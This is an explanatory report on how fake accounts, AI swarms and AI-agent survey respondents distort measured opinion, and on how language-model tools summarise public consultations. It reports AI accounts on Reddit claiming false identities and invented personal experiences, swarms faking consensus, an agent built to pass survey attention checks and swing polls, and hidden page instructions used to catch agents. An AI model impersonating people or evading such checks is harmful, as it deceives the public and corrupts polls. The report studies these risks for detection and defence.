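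Other fake accounts do seem to serve a client. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026) describes a network that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia and opposed export controls, and traces it to an Israeli influence operation. A co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs AI influencers for advertisers, told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached it. He said Doublespeed refused the work but that many competitors accept it. He estimated that a post like the pro-Trump ones costs $1 to $3.

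### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

The pro-Trump accounts repeated themselves, which made them easy to connect. Schroeder and colleagues are more concerned about accounts that don't. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs in which a language model decides what to do next) that

1. keep persistent identities and memories,
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
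3. adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's replies,
4. need little human oversight, and
5. can operate across several platforms.

A swarm of AI-run personas could create synthetic consensus, a false impression that many separate people have come to agree. Dietz (2026), in *The next generation of disinformation*, summarises it as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". The agents could do this without any individual claim being false, by bringing the same message to different communities, adapting it to how each one talks, and liking each other's posts.

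Bought likes only raise a number, whereas a hundred personas with different histories and reasons for supporting a car ban look like a hundred people who made up their minds separately.

Parts of this already exist. The NATO centre's researchers built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on all seven platforms without human help after the initial set-up. It therefore had the fourth and fifth properties, but it followed fixed prompts and didn't adapt to replies. The University of Cambridge also mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

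The evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from simulation. Orlando and colleagues had ten agents promote a candidate to 40 simulated ordinary users. In one version the agents were given only their goal, in another they were also told who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed and chose a strategy. The agents coordinated almost as much when they were told who their teammates were as when they discussed strategy. The ordinary users were also language models, so the experiment can't show how real people would react.

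Much of the rest is projection. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could control thousands of personas, test millions of variations of a message and slowly change a community's norms. They describe their predictions of the resulting harm to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. In a later article, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume and translation.

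### Do influence operations change minds?

Russia's influence operation during the 2016 US election is the best-studied case, and it seems to have achieved little on Twitter. Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

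This is good evidence against a large effect on the average user, but weaker evidence about the most exposed users, because 1% of the sample is only 15 people. The study measured users' own opinions and votes, so it could have missed a change in how popular they thought a view was.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can remove limits on the 2016 Russian operation. People had to write the posts, which made them expensive and slow to produce and improve. AI does remove these limits, but it isn't clear that they made the operation fail. Posts from news media and politicians outnumbered the Russian ones by about 35 to 1, and the Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. More text doesn't solve either problem unless the new accounts can also get attention from people who disagree.

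A covert experiment on Reddit provides some field evidence that AI-run personas can change people's minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the experiment's 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose one. In 43% of the comments the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience that it couldn't have had. Users can give an award to a comment that changes their mind, and the publicly reported totals were 6 to 12 awards per account.

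So AI accounts could take part in a real forum for months and persuade some of its members. But people go to this forum to have their opinions challenged, and an award reflects an immediate reaction that may not last. The accounts also posted about one comment in each of 1,515 discussions, so the experiment tested single arguments. It provides almost no evidence about synthetic consensus, where many accounts appear to agree.

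There is less evidence from actual campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than human-made content. AI companies that investigated operations using their models found few signs that people had widely shared the material. Only around 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated, though that share leaves out AI text that nobody recognised. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. This is evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but the propaganda may still persuade very few people.

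Reach also differs a lot between campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how posts spread during the 2019 British election. The study also simulated how posts would spread through the retweet networks of 19 information operations. In several of these, the campaign's accounts were placed as well as or better than the same number of accounts chosen for their central position. The result for Russia in 2016 may therefore not hold for every operation, at least for reach. The simulations don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

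### Finding accounts that act alike

A single convincing fake account is hard to identify, so researchers often look for groups of accounts. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while concealing who runs them or that they are connected. Detection tools search for accounts that behave more alike than expected by chance, for example by posting the same links, repeating the same text or reacting within seconds of each other.

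The result of a test for coordinated accounts depends on its assumptions about how independent people would behave. Suppose 10,000 links are circulating on a platform and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. On average, they will have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common, so if they have 10 in common, they are almost certainly connected in some way. But if both accounts post only about the car ban, and only 40 links about it exist, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10, and an overlap of 10 is no longer suspicious.

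Genuine grassroots activity can look like a campaign. After a shocking event, thousands of strangers may post the same video under the same hashtag within an hour. Di Marco and colleagues call the British accounts "coordinated" but don't call them "inauthentic", because their data couldn't show whether the accounts were genuine.

AI creates the opposite problem, since a language model can word every message differently. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this on Telegram, an app with public channels that broadcast to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 channels covering the 2025 conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then planted AI-written campaigns among these messages, so they knew which detections were correct.

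Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or left out the links. A detector that compared meaning across languages could still find loud campaigns, but it missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more than others, so a platform that acted on its flags automatically could silence one side more than the other.

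Timing was an unreliable sign of coordination because genuine channels also forwarded posts quickly. A tenth of genuine forwards came within about two minutes of the original post. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, messages about the conflict rose to ten times their usual daily number, an increase that didn't require a hidden organiser.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also hid campaigns in a simulated Telegram where language models wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed there because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. Ordinary posts on real platforms could also become more alike if many genuine users let chatbots write them.

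Some campaigns use AI text but no fake accounts. An app sends supporters a message that AI has rewritten in each person's own style, and they post it as their own. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Checking identities wouldn't stop this, since every account belongs to a real person who chose to post. These people may well support the cause, so counting them could give an accurate number of supporters. But the audience can't see that one office started the conversation and wrote all the messages.

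## How fake accounts and fake respondents shift a measured percentage

How far fake accounts distort a percentage depends on their share of the data and how differently they answer from everyone else. Suppose an analyst records the views of 1,200 accounts on banning cars from a city centre. Real people own 1,000 of the accounts, and 400 of those people support the ban. The other 200 accounts are fake, and all of them support it. The analyst counts 600 supporters and reports an even split, although only 40% of the real people are in favour.

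The contamination rate, *b*, is the share of the data that comes from fabricated or insincere sources. If *p* is support among the genuine sources and *q* is support among the fakes, then

observed share = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*.

If *b* is one in six, *p* is 40% and *q* is 100%, the measured percentage is 33.3% + 16.7% = 50%. The error is the measured percentage minus *p*, which equals *b*(*q* − *p*).

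Fakes that split the same way as real people don't change the percentage, however many there are. Fakes that all take one side do the most damage when real opinion is closely divided. To produce an apparent 50%, they have to make up 37.5% of the data if real support is 20%, but less than 4% if it is 48%. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this distortion if the share of fakes stays the same.

An analyst who knew *b* and *q* could calculate the genuine share as *p* = (observed share − *bq*)/(1 − *b*). In practice, both are usually guesses. If the observed share is 50%, all the fakes are in favour and the contamination rate is between 10% and 20%, genuine support could be anywhere from 37.5% to 44%. That range is slightly wider than the full width of the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000.

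### What filters fix and what they break

Suppose a filter removes 80% of the fakes and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine accounts. In the example, that leaves 40 fakes, 380 genuine supporters and 570 genuine opponents. Measured support is 420 out of 990, or 42.4%, so the filter has removed about three quarters of the error. Losing 50 genuine accounts makes almost no difference because the filter takes the same share from each side.

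The filter's mistakes matter much more if they fall on one side. Suppose a shopkeepers' association gives opponents of the ban a standard text to post, and the filter treats repeated text as a sign of a fake. It still catches 80% of the fakes, but it now removes 20% of the real opponents and none of the real supporters. That leaves 440 accounts in favour and 480 against, or 47.8% support, almost as far off as with no filter. Even if the filter caught every fake, measured support would be 45.5%. If it caught 80% of the fakes but removed 20% of the real supporters and none of the real opponents, measured support would be 37.5%, below the true figure.

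Real detectors can have this fault, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis found on Telegram. To judge a filter, an analyst therefore needs its error rate for each side of the dispute as well as its overall error rate. Measuring the rate for each side requires running the filter on accounts already known to be genuine.

### Counting posts, accounts and people

Many estimates count posts instead of accounts, which makes them easier to distort. An operator has to pay for each new fake account, but another post from an existing one costs almost nothing. If 1% of accounts are fake and each posts 20 times as often as a real one, the fakes write 20 of every 119 posts, or 17%. If all the fake posts express support, they raise measured support from 40% to 50%.

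Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is an extreme case. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts, or 0.02% of users, wrote 32.4% of the comments. Nearly all of their 131,000 comments appeared on one day, and when more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although the comments varied enough that there may have been several operators.

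Suppose these comments had been about the car ban, with the four accounts in favour and 40% support in all the other comments. Counting every comment would have shown 59% support. If each account had been counted once instead, the four accounts would have added about a hundredth of a percentage point to the 40%.

Counting accounts works only if each account represents a different person, and on Moltbook that wasn't the case. According to Li, security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, an average of 88 agents each. In addition, 39% of comments had no author name, so an analyst couldn't have assigned them to an account.

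### Predicting elections from Twitter

Even if a filter removed every fake, the result would be the share of support among genuine users only, and they may differ from the population. Early attempts to predict elections from Twitter (now X) had this problem.

*Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) analysed about 100,000 tweets that mentioned parties or politicians before Germany's 2009 federal election. Each party's share of the mentions was close to its share of the vote, even though the method ignored whether a tweet praised or insulted the party. The mean absolute error was 1.65 percentage points.

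The result depended on which parties the researchers counted, and they had included only those already in parliament. *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, 2012) added the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom, and found that it had more mentions than any other party, although it won 2% of the vote. The error also changed with the choice of days.

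Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011) took methods that had reportedly worked elsewhere and applied them to several US congressional elections from 2010. In *How (Not) to Predict Elections*, they report no correlation between the methods' results and the outcomes. Gayo-Avello had also tried to reproduce the 2008 presidential result from tweets and greatly overestimated Barack Obama's victory.

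These studies came out after the elections they covered, when a researcher can choose the parties, dates and keywords that fit the result. A method that matches one past election may therefore have little predictive value. Fake accounts add to this problem, but the German error happened mostly because real Pirate supporters were unusually keen on Twitter.

### Bogus answers and rare opinions

An opt-in poll asks everyone the same question, but anyone can join, usually for a small reward per survey, and some people click through as fast as they can to collect it. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. Most of them probably don't care about the result, so they distort an even split less than a political campaign would, but they can greatly distort estimates of rare opinions.

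Suppose 2% of the public holds some extreme view and 5% of respondents answer at random between yes and no. The poll will show 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, more than double the true figure. Over half of the yes answers are random, so any description of "the people who hold this view" will mostly describe bogus respondents. The same 5% would change the measured support for an opinion held by 40% of the public by only half a point.

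Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Genuine respondents would almost never say yes, so nearly all of that 10% were bogus respondents. If bogus respondents say yes half the time, about a fifth of the sample was bogus.

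Contamination can be much higher in a subgroup than in the whole sample. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for these groups, so claiming to belong to one gives access to more surveys. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people has 50 bogus respondents and 150 genuine young adults. If 30 of the bogus respondents say they are young, they make up one in six of the apparent young adults, although only 5% of all respondents are bogus.

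This seems to have happened in a British poll on churchgoing. In April 2025 the Bible Society published *The Quiet Revival*, which claimed that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a rise among the young. The society withdrew the report in 2026 after YouGov, which ran the poll, found fraudulent respondents. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the survey had quotas for young people of different ethnicities, and fraudulent answers have more effect in hard-to-reach groups because fewer genuine people are available. YouGov said it hadn't applied some of its anti-fraud measures effectively, and that the fraud made "a few points difference" to the main result, compared with a total reported rise of four points.

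NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that in the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses a random sample, 5% of adults attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, down from 8% in 2018. Among adults under 35, the figure was 4% and changed little over that period. The Bible Society has pointed out that YouGov's error doesn't make every finding wrong, but the poll can't support those findings, and the random sample contradicts the most striking one.

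### Three ways to remove bogus respondents

Mercer compared three methods of screening on the same 11,114 respondents:

- Trap questions ask about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the space station or using a made-up social network called Fizzypress. The method removes anyone who says yes to at least one of four.
- Sentry, a commercial prescreening system, asks a few questions before the survey and checks details such as the respondent's device and location.
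- Voter file matching asks for a name and address and keeps only people who appear in a national database of voters.

There is no list of which respondents were actually bogus, so Mercer looked for signs of careless answering before and after applying each method. One sign was saying yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Another was a written answer that made no sense or looked AI-generated. A third was an effect of answer order. Half the sample saw the options reversed, which shouldn't matter to people who read them, but inattentive people tend to pick from the top.

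| Method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Problematic written answers | Average order effect, in points | Harris's lead over Trump, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 | 0 |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 | 3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 | 6 |
| Voter file matching | 64% | 12% | Almost unchanged | 9 | 7 |

Trap questions and prescreening gave similar improvements, but prescreening removed over 3,000 more people, some of whom were probably genuine. However, prescreening also left a higher share of relevant written answers.

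Matching respondents to a voter file made the data worse because it removed careful people who valued their privacy and kept many bogus respondents. About half the sample refused to give a name and address, and these people were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Many bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

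Screening out bogus respondents can make a poll less accurate, as the last column of the table shows. Without screening, the poll had Kamala Harris and Donald Trump tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. Every screening method shifted the margin towards Harris and so moved the poll further from the election result. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had partly offset this by more often saying they voted for Trump. Those who gave problematic written answers favoured Trump by 29 points.

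Party loyalty probably doesn't explain this. In an earlier Pew study of three opt-in samples, the people who said yes to almost everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about the 2020 election. Mercer thinks many of them just name the winner. If so, *q* can change from one election to the next, and a correction based on one poll may be wrong for another. A poll's agreement with an election result would also be weak evidence that its respondents are genuine.

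### AI agents that pass the checks

Trap questions catch people who don't read them, but an AI agent can read every question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to find out whether it could pass for a careful human respondent. The agent worked as follows:

1. The program gave the model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests) an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party.
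2. It extracted each question from the survey page, turning sound and pictures into text.
3. The model answered as that person, using a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent.
4. The program entered the answer with human-like mouse movements, reading times and typing, including typing errors.

The model's prompt, about 500 words long, gave general instructions on how to behave but no guidance on particular questions. In 6,000 attempts at 20 types of standard attention check, the agent made 10 mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, and the agent declined 97.7% of them. Some of its answers still showed too much knowledge for a typical person, such as when it named three quarters of the state capitals.

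Westwood then instructed the agents to favour one party or the other. Support for the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election rose from 38% to 97% with the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with the pro-Democratic one. The agents still reported roughly the same mix of party loyalties, so weighting the poll by party wouldn't have exposed them.

Between 10 and 52 such fakes would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. These numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is 16 people, so 17 extra respondents for the other side would reverse it. In a poll of that size with 40% for the car ban and 60% against, reversing the result would take more than 320 fakes.

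The calculation assumes that the fake respondents are already in the sample. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would first need accounts on a survey panel (a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys), and that the panel would then have to select them. Westwood also took most of the test answers directly from the model, skipping the slower step of entering them on a survey page, but did demonstrate the full process.

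In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than going undetected in a managed panel, where the company can check devices, account histories and unusual patterns across many surveys. This is a fair objection to the word "existential", and Westwood's study didn't test their claim. One of these critics works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it.

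### How common AI respondents are

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured AI-agent responding using tests they had first tried on 211 people in person. The trial was important because people often failed some of the supposed AI tests. Five tests separated people from agents well, including one based on typing patterns and others that hid instructions in transparent text, which agents read but people don't see.

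Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests. On the seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers from elsewhere, so the 41% doesn't measure the share of AI agents.

These respondents also changed the result of an opinion question. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The MTurk average was 2.33. Once the researchers excluded everyone who had failed, it fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the average among people tested in person.

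Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found lower rates in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, they detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. The MTurk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of AI agents.

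Prolific paid for this study and developed the detection tool it tested. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones, but Westwood objected that outside researchers couldn't check it. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than other participants.

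The two studies' findings are closer than their headline numbers. Both found MTurk by far the worst, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Prolific and people tested in person. The tests Zhang and colleagues used also catch people who use AI for a few answers, whom Gordon and colleagues counted separately. Fully automated respondents therefore seem to have been rare on the better platforms when these studies collected their data. Human fraud is an older and probably larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money and trade MTurk identification numbers on Facebook.

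A low rate of fake respondents matters more if the agents all support the same cause. If 16 of the 1,600 respondents in a poll (1%) are agents backing one candidate, they can cancel a one-point lead. People who run agents only to collect the reward have no reason to coordinate answers like this.

Someone who wants to influence a poll may accept costs that would make survey fraud unprofitable. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and it passed every one it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so anyone using it to collect survey payments would lose money. But 52 such responses, enough to reverse any of the seven polls in Westwood's example, would cost about $324. The attacker would still need the accounts and advance knowledge of the tests, so pollsters have good reason to keep changing the tests.

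Cheaper agents are also improving. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer using free software and downloadable models, so the only cost per survey was electricity. These three did about as well as the commercial agents.

Every agent failed at least one check, but they failed different ones. Two commercial agents were detectable because they pasted text, which the free agents never did. The free agents always followed an instruction hidden in the page, while most of the commercial agents ignored it. Written answers were the best overall way to tell agents from a comparison group of 3,242 people. This advantage may not last, because the researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026 and didn't train the models to write like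 survey respondents.

### Why probability panels are harder to flood

A probability panel limits fraud through the way it recruits. Pew Research Center illustrates the difference in financial incentive with a hypothetical fraudster who uses five AI-run accounts to take opt-in surveys. If each account took 200 surveys a day at $1 each, the fraudster could earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 per survey, so a member who had AI answer all of them would make about $22 a month.

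The low reward wouldn't stop somebody who wants to change the result, but nobody can volunteer for the panel. To add 17 fake respondents, an attacker would need to control 17 of the households that Pew picked at random and recruited. Westwood also thinks that samples recruited this way are probably immune to such an attack.

Real panel members can still give careless answers or have a chatbot write them, but each person who does so corrupts one set of answers instead of thousands and usually has no connection to the others. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that face-to-face interviews, which two long-running American surveys still use, also remove nearly all of this risk. This protection requires recruiting people offline, which takes time and money.

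## How language models summarise what people have said

A summary can misrepresent public opinion even when every comment behind it is genuine. Suppose a city receives 100 comments on its plan to close the centre to cars. Seventy people welcome the plan because they want cleaner air, 25 oppose it because shops need deliveries, and 5 disabled residents who can't use the bus want an exemption. A language model might write that residents broadly welcome the plan for its cleaner air, although some worry about deliveries. All of that is true, but a councillor who reads only the summary won't know that anyone asked for an exemption.

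### From comments to a summary

The British government has tested language models on real consultations, in which officials invite comments on a proposal before they decide. It runs around 600 a year, and some get more than 100,000 responses. A government team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort them. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes most of the usual pipeline:

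1. Software reads the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. Officials check the list and can add, edit or remove themes.
3. A language model assigns each response to one or more themes.
4. A program counts the responses under each theme.
5. Officials, or another model, write the summary.

A rare concern may never get onto the list of themes. The Department for Transport has a similar tool, and its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the tool's themes with those that people had found in the same responses without seeing the tool's work. The tool found about 75% of the people's themes. People miss rare themes too, partly because they usually draw up the list from a sample. The department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of respondents raise a point, a random sample of 150 responses has a 22% chance of missing it.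 A model that reads every response doesn't have this problem, though it can still leave the point off its list.

Checking the list reveals a missing point only if the checker reads a comment that makes it. An official who reads 20 of the 100 comments on the car ban, chosen at random, has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the five requests for an exemption. Officials can also lose a point by merging it into a broader theme. If they merge "exemption for disabled residents" into "transport and access", the five comments are still counted, but nobody can tell from the list what they asked for.

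At the third step, the model may miss a theme that is on the list. In Consult's largest test, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels to the tool's work and removed 6,498. If the reviewers were right, the tool's counts were too low overall.

Counting mentions of a topic doesn't show which side people are on. Someone who mentions deliveries may oppose the ban, or may think vans will get through more easily without other traffic. The Consult tool therefore labels agreement and disagreement separately, according to *Consult*, a description from DSIT, the ministry responsible for it.

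Counts also depend on who organised the responses. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through four campaigns. The campaign responses may all be sincere, but the totals partly measure how many people each campaign reached. The Commission noted where campaign responses had increased the number of answers to a question, and it considered two of the campaigns separately because their responses didn't follow its questionnaire.

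Whoever writes the summary then has to leave things out. When the Commission asked what people wanted most from the water system, 361 people chose "other" and explained their answer. The published summary lists the top five themes in these explanations, from nationalisation at 19% to regulation and accountability at 9%. A concern shared by 30 people, or about 8%, wouldn't have made the list.

### The F1 score and the tests of Consult

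Evaluators usually measure the third step, the assignment of themes, with the F1 score. Suppose a resident welcomes cleaner air but also wants the exemption. A human reviewer assigns both themes to the comment, and the tool assigns only clean air. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, which is 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, which is 1 out of 2. The F1 score combines them:

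F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

If the tool and the reviewer agree completely on the next comment, that comment scores 1, and the average for the two comments is 0.83. The reviewer may be wrong, since people often disagree about what a comment is about, so a tool's score is more informative alongside the score for agreement between two reviewers.

Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult* gives an F1 score of 0.76 and reports that reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult was next used in a larger exercise for the Water Commission. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives two scores for that exercise, one from each group of reviewers.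 Consult sorted the Water Commission responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

In the third and largest test, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from a consultation on disability benefits. The test also included a separate check of responses from a campaign website.

| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
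|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first check | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second check | About 0.86 | Not measured |

On these figures, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and usually better. There are reasons to think the figures slightly overstate Consult's agreement with people.

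In the disability consultation, the 0.710 and 0.816 figures come from different rounds of checking. Policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the rounds, and a clearer list would have made the task easier for everyone. The campaign responses allow a comparison within a single round, where the tool scored slightly lower than the reviewers. The tool's score nearly doubled in the second round, which could be because the themes were better or because reviewers accepted more of its suggestions.

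Reviewers in that consultation saw Consult's themes before deciding whether to change them, and took a median of 19 seconds per response. A reviewer who would have chosen a different theme on a blank form may let a reasonable suggestion stand. In the Department for Transport's results, the tool's F1 score was 0.75 when people had assigned themes without seeing its answers, and 0.93 in live use, where they corrected its answers. Seeing the suggestions may explain some of the difference, but the two tests also used different questions.

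The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups of water reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the tool could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group of reviewers that agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time could have scored as high as 77.5% on the tool's measure. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and show a smaller advantage for Consult.

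### What agreement on themes leaves out

A tool can get a high F1 score while mislabelling every comment from a small group, because each response has equal weight in the average. If a tool labels 95 of the 100 comments on the car ban perfectly and gets the five requests for an exemption completely wrong, it scores 0.95, higher than Consult did in any of these tests.

The Incubator for AI also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the order of the most common themes in the disability consultation. Themes moved by half a place on average, which is reassuring for anyone who only needs to know the main concerns. But the check left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, and it would have left out the exemption if one fewer response had requested it.

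Agreement on which themes apply also can't show that the list of themes was complete, since the tool and the reviewers choose from the same list. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that the list had no major gaps. That is reasonable for common themes, but 4.5% of the main round is about 3,200 responses, which could include some concerns that many people shared. Responses from disabled and non-disabled people received this label at almost the same rate (4.41% and 4.39%), so the gaps in the list didn't affect one of those groups more than the other.

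The F1 score does not cover the fifth step. Even if Consult assigned every theme correctly, the paragraph a minister reads could still report 25% as "some".

### The stress test on local plans

English councils have tried PlanAI, a tool that matches comments to the policies in a council's local plan (its rules for where and what to build) and then writes a summary of the comments. The University of Liverpool and the planning service for Greater Cambridge developed it. In an early trial it summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that had taken staff 18.5 hours. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), from the British housing ministry (MHCLG), describes how five more planning authorities then tested it on their own consultations.

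MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (July 2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but only for one part of the work. Some authorities took two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and repeat the analysis until the output was usable.

Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, found that the tool attached some comments to the wrong policy, and overlapping policies made this worse. If an objection to tall buildings ends up under "design" instead of "housing", the officer revising the housing policy may never see it. Some thematic reports also failed at first to distinguish issues that had drawn many responses from those that had drawn few, and the authorities had to adjust the model's settings to fix this.

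These findings are useful for showing where such a tool goes wrong, but the ministry gives no error rate, so they don't show how often. Planning officers still have to check the output, which the ministry compares to a very good first draft.

When residents submit a comment, Greater Cambridge also shows them an AI summary of it, which they can correct before it goes to the council. This should catch misunderstandings of single comments, though a later step could still leave a comment out. Residents could also opt out of AI summaries. About 5% of respondents did so in the latest consultation, and staff read their responses themselves.

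### Whose views a summary covers

To find out whether models drop minority views, researchers need to know how well a summary represents each contributor. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, health insurance and tipping. Five models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

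The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. This let them score summaries from 18 models against every opinion that had gone into them, which would have been far too much work for human raters. The judge's predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at about 0.48, compared with around 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model tested. This correlation is still moderate, so the judge is better at comparing averages over many opinions than at predicting whether one person would feel represented.

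The 18 models did about equally well, with average scores between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

For the test on minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on whether Trump's tariffs would be good for the country, and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. Few people placed themselves in the minority on tariffs, which the researchers think made their views easier to overlook.

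People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, especially if they judge by what they see online. A second test therefore used software, rather than people's own descriptions, to pick out the opinions least like the others on each of the ten questions. The models represented these opinions less well by 0.036 on average, compared with a gap of 0.001 when the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random. The gap for the least typical opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so switching models wouldn't have helped much.

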